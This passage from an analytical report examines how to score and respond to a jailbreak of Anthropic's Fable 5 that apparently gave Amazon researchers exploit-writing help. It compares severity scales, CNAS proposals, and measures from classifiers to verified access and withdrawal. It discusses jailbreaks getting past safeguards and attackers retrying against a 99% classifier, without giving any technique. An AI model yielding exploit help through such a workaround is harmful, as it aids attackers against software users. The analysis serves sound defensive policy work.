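If weaker models could do everything Fable 5 did for Amazon, the capability gain is zero and the other scores don't matter. The middle column covers the case where the technique would have saved an attacker some effort compared with using GPT-5.5. Scope scores 1 there because the researchers found several flaws but obtained only one kind of help. Deployment also scores 1 because, by Moussouris's account, they had to turn the output into test scripts by hand. The last column is based on the claim in Fox Business that the workaround gave access to the model's full cyber abilities, which is close to the Forum's definition of a 3 for capability gain.

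The totals differ only because of capability gain and scope. The Forum's scale therefore can't settle the dispute between Anthropic and the officials, but it narrows the dispute to what the technique could do on hard tasks, which testers could find out.

The table also shows that raising capability gain from 0 to 1 moves the total from 0 to 5, because the other three scores count only when capability gain is above 0. Anthropic's draft has the same feature. A developer that wanted a low rating would only need to successfully argue that other tools already offer the same help.

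### Problems with the scales

#### The baseline rises

The measured danger of a jailbreak falls as rival models improve. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (February 2026) acknowledges that a capability that is advanced today may later become "commonplace defensive practice."

The baseline had already risen a long way by the autumn. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* covers tests of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. In 410 attempts to attack Google Chrome in a closed test environment, GLM-5.3 produced 50 complete exploits and Mythos 56, a difference small enough to be chance. On one of Anthropic's harder internal tests, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos 6%. Anthropic competes with such models and has a reason to stress their dangers, but the article also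 cites a CAISI report from late September that rated GLM-5.3 similar to Mythos at automating exploits.

A jailbreak that gave the public Mythos's skill at writing exploits would probably have earned the highest score for capability gain in June. By October an assessor could have argued for a much lower score. A lower score makes some sense because withdrawing Fable 5 doesn't stop an attacker who has downloaded GLM-5.3. But the potential victims are no safer than in June unless their defences have improved. GLM-5.3 also takes enormous computing power to run, so a small-time criminal who could afford a Fable 5 subscription might still gain from the jailbreak.

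Including models with weak safeguards in the baseline creates another problem. If assessors count what a jailbroken Grok can do as already available, a jailbreak of Fable 5 scores lower because Grok's safeguards are poor. SpaceXAI could likewise defend Grok by pointing to any jailbroken model that matches it, so each company could excuse its own failure by citing the other's. Assessors could avoid most of this problem by counting only the help that rival products give without a jailbreak, plus whatever people can get from models they have already downloaded.

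#### Developers score their own products

*Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, objects that a scale maintained by the companies whose models it rates will lack credibility. It would prefer that an existing standards group maintain the scale, such as OWASP, a software security nonprofit that is developing its own scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The newsletter's writer is a founding member of that project, so he isn't neutral either. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* sees Anthropic's draft as part of a bid to set rules for the whole industry, but it agrees, while admitting its knowledge is limited, that the Amazon jailbreak was minor at most.

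Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to replace their own opaque rubrics with a common one. A public scale would at least let outsiders see the score a company gave and dispute it. But they would also need access to the model and to the evidence for the capability-gain score, and Amazon's report is still unpublished.

#### Breadth counts for little

Each of the Forum's four components can contribute at most 3 of 12 points, so breadth makes up no more than a quarter of the total. 0DIN, a programme that collects reports of AI jailbreaks, uses a very different formula. In 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, the score is

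10 × (0.25 × V + 0.15 × M + 0.30 × S + 0.30 × F)

where V, M and S are the shares of vendors, models and subjects on which the technique works, and F is the average fidelity of the answers (roughly, how fully they deliver what the attacker asked for). In 0DIN's own example, a technique works on 3 of 5 vendors, 7 of 10 models and 2 of 3 subjects, with 80% fidelity, and scores 6.95 out of 10.

Reach therefore makes up 70% of 0DIN's score, and the formula has no term for capability gain. A technique that got tutorial-level hacking advice from every model could score close to 10 on 0DIN's scale but 0 for capability gain on the Forum's. 0DIN's score is useful for judging how badly a safeguard has failed. The Forum's and Anthropic's scales are better suited to deciding on withdrawal, because that decision depends on the harm that could follow.

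Even so, simply adding the scores can give too much weight to breadth. Suppose one jailbreak scores 3 for gain and 0 for scope, and another 1 for gain and 3 for scope, with everything else equal. The second jailbreak is broad but weak, yet its total is one point higher. The Forum's ceiling would presumably prevent it from also getting the higher rating.

#### No score for withdrawal

Software security has a standard severity score, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, US federal agencies used it for years to set repair deadlines. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has since replaced that approach with one that also considers factors such as whether attackers are exploiting a flaw. The newsletter cites research suggesting that agencies choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone did no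 better than if they had chosen at random. A rule that withdrew a model at, say, CJS-3 could fail in a similar way, because none of the four axes measures whether anyone is using the jailbreak.

For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banking systems, Anthropic promises to begin deploying "preliminary mitigations" as soon as it has confirmed the severity. It doesn't say whether these could include taking the model offline. Because Anthropic doesn't commit to withdrawal even in that example, its severity scale is of little help to officials deciding whether a jailbreak justifies a recall, as they had to in June.

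The government may have its own threshold, but the public can't check it. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported in August that only companies that may take part in the voluntary reviews will see the framework for vetting new models. Those companies could plan around a secret threshold, but their customers could not.

### CNAS's recommendations

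CNAS published its recommendations on 26 June, while Fable 5 was offline. It proposed that CAISI and the National Security Agency run a permanent process for handling jailbreaks. The two agencies would receive new reports, reproduce and test the techniques, judge the risk, inform the rest of the government and authorise public disclosure. They would also meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders had the advantage.

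Under this proposal, the government would judge each jailbreak by its universality, the danger of what it unlocks, how many people can obtain it, and its depth. Depth refers to whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange or also on long tasks that the model carries out by itself. Neither of the industry scales scores depth separately. A separate score would have been useful in June because, according to Stamos, Amazon's researchers had not claimed success on long tasks.

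CNAS wants the response to match the risk. Its options include patching the jailbreak, correcting the safeguards more broadly, limiting access to people with verified identities, and cutting off public access. It doesn't say which level of risk calls for which option, so officials would still have to decide that themselves. But they would at least have to consider patching and restricted access before cutting off the public.

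### Measures short of withdrawal

The table lists the main options, starting with those that disrupt ordinary users least. The exact order depends on how widely a developer applies each one.

| Measure | What it can stop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted classifier | The reported technique | May miss variants |
| Wider safety margin | The technique and many variants | Blocks more ordinary work |
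| Rerouting a subject to a weaker model | Any gain over the weaker model in that subject | The system has to recognise the subject |
| Account bans | Attackers the developer has identified | Usually come after some misuse, and people can open new accounts |
| Access for verified users only | Anonymous attackers | Takes time to set up, and accounts can be stolen |
| Suspending one function | Every attack that needs the function | Some functions are essential to ordinary users |
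| Suspending the model | All misuse of that model | Everyone loses it, and attackers can use other models |

#### The June repair

In June Anthropic chose a targeted classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It adds that the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. Resilient Cyber writes that CAISI independently verified the 99% figure, but in its post Anthropic says only that CAISI viewed the safeguards as a whole favourably.

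The quality of those few answers matters because attackers can retry. Even at a 1% success rate, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. The repair is therefore adequate only if those successes are useless or Anthropic's staff notice the failed attempts first.

Anthropic hasn't said how many more harmless coding requests the new classifier blocks. If programmers sent 20 million harmless requests a day and the classifier wrongly blocked one more in every thousand (invented figures), it would block 20,000 more a day. Those requests would go to Opus 4.8 instead, which is annoying but much less disruptive than 19 days without Fable 5.

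How long the repair took is unclear. The announcement came 18 days after the order, but that time also included reviewing Amazon's evidence and negotiating with officials. If Anthropic's staff needed only a few days to build and test the classifier, most of the outage was not spent fixing the reported fault.

#### What Anthropic could have done on the first evening

In David Sacks's account of 12 June, Anthropic could either fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Press accounts of the talks don't mention a temporary measure in between.

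Rerouting more requests was an obvious step to try before withdrawal, because Fable 5 already passed blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic could probably have started rerouting a wider range of requests within hours. Rerouted users would have got no more help than Opus 4.8, an older public model, already gave.

The classifiers had failed to recognise what Amazon's researchers were doing as security work, so Anthropic might have had to reroute nearly all requests to repair code to be sure of catching it. Programmers would have lost much of what they were paying for, but people using Fable 5 to write, translate or analyse documents could have carried on. If the fix took two weeks, the loss would still have been much smaller than from a full shutdown.

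Anthropic could also have suspended long autonomous runs, in which the model works on a task for hours. A time limit would have blocked the long searches that Stamos considers Mythos's real strength, without affecting short tasks. Fable 5 could still have found individual flaws, as it did for Amazon.

Neither measure would have satisfied an official who believed that Fable 5 was too capable for foreigners to use with any safeguards.

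#### Bans and verified users

Anthropic already bans accounts when it catches people using them to prepare cyberattacks. IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026) describes a study of 832 of the accounts banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 were used to prepare for an attack, for example by writing malware, and 54 were used to help someone move around inside a network they had already entered.

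The same study suggests that dangerous accounts are getting harder to pick out. The least skilled attackers used about 16 different techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, so the number of techniques is a poor guide to an attacker's skill. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the next six. All the figures come from people Anthropic caught, so they can't be used to estimate how many it missed.

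Account bans work best when few people know the jailbreak. Anthropic can then search its 30 days of stored traffic for the technique and close the accounts involved. Once thousands of people know it, new accounts may appear faster than staff can review them.

Checking users in advance avoids that race and could also let Anthropic unblock exploit development for legitimate users of Fable 5. Officials accepted a version of this for Mythos 5 on 26 June, when Lutnick cleared a list of named organisations. But honest people who work alone, or in countries without easily checked records, may be unable to qualify, while a foreign intelligence service can probably steal or buy an approved identity.

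A company can't check millions of customers in the 90 minutes that Anthropic was given on 12 June, according to its source. If developers and officials want verified access as an alternative to withdrawal, developers need to collect the information for checking customers before an emergency.

### When patching isn't enough

Developers cannot make a model completely safe by patching it. In June 2026, Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, published a proof that no finite set of safeguards can stop every possible harmful prompt, according to Resilient Cyber. The proof extends Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that any consistent, rule-based system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

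Vassilev's result means that some jailbreak always remains, but it doesn't show that anyone can find it with reasonable effort. A safeguard that takes a skilled team a year to beat is imperfect, but it is much better than one that takes an afternoon. CNAS likewise holds that all models are vulnerable in principle, but that developers can harden them to make attacks as difficult as possible.

Whether patching is sufficient depends partly on how quickly the developer can fix each jailbreak and how quickly attackers can find another. Suppose the developer needs three days to notice and fix each new variant. If attackers then need 27 days to find another, the model is exposed for 3 days in every 30, or 10% of the time. If they need only one day, it is exposed for 3 days in every 4, or 75%. In the second case the developer has to do more than update the classifier for one technique, for example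 by widening the safety margin or limiting who can use the function. In February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute developed an automated method for finding jailbreaks in closed models, which CNAS says has made them easier to discover. Unless defences improve as fast, more models will be in the second situation.

Patching can also fail for dual-use requests, because a classifier can't determine the intentions of someone who asks for a bug fix. If giving the answer to a malicious user would be dangerous, the developer has to find out who is asking or stop giving that answer to the public.

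A third difficulty arises if attackers have already used the jailbreak to obtain exploits. A patch prevents them from getting more help, but neither patching nor withdrawing the model takes away the exploits they have. CNAS therefore recommends that the government also help secure the systems that attackers are likely to target. If someone has used a model to write an attack on hospital software, the most urgent job is to repair the software in every hospital that runs it.
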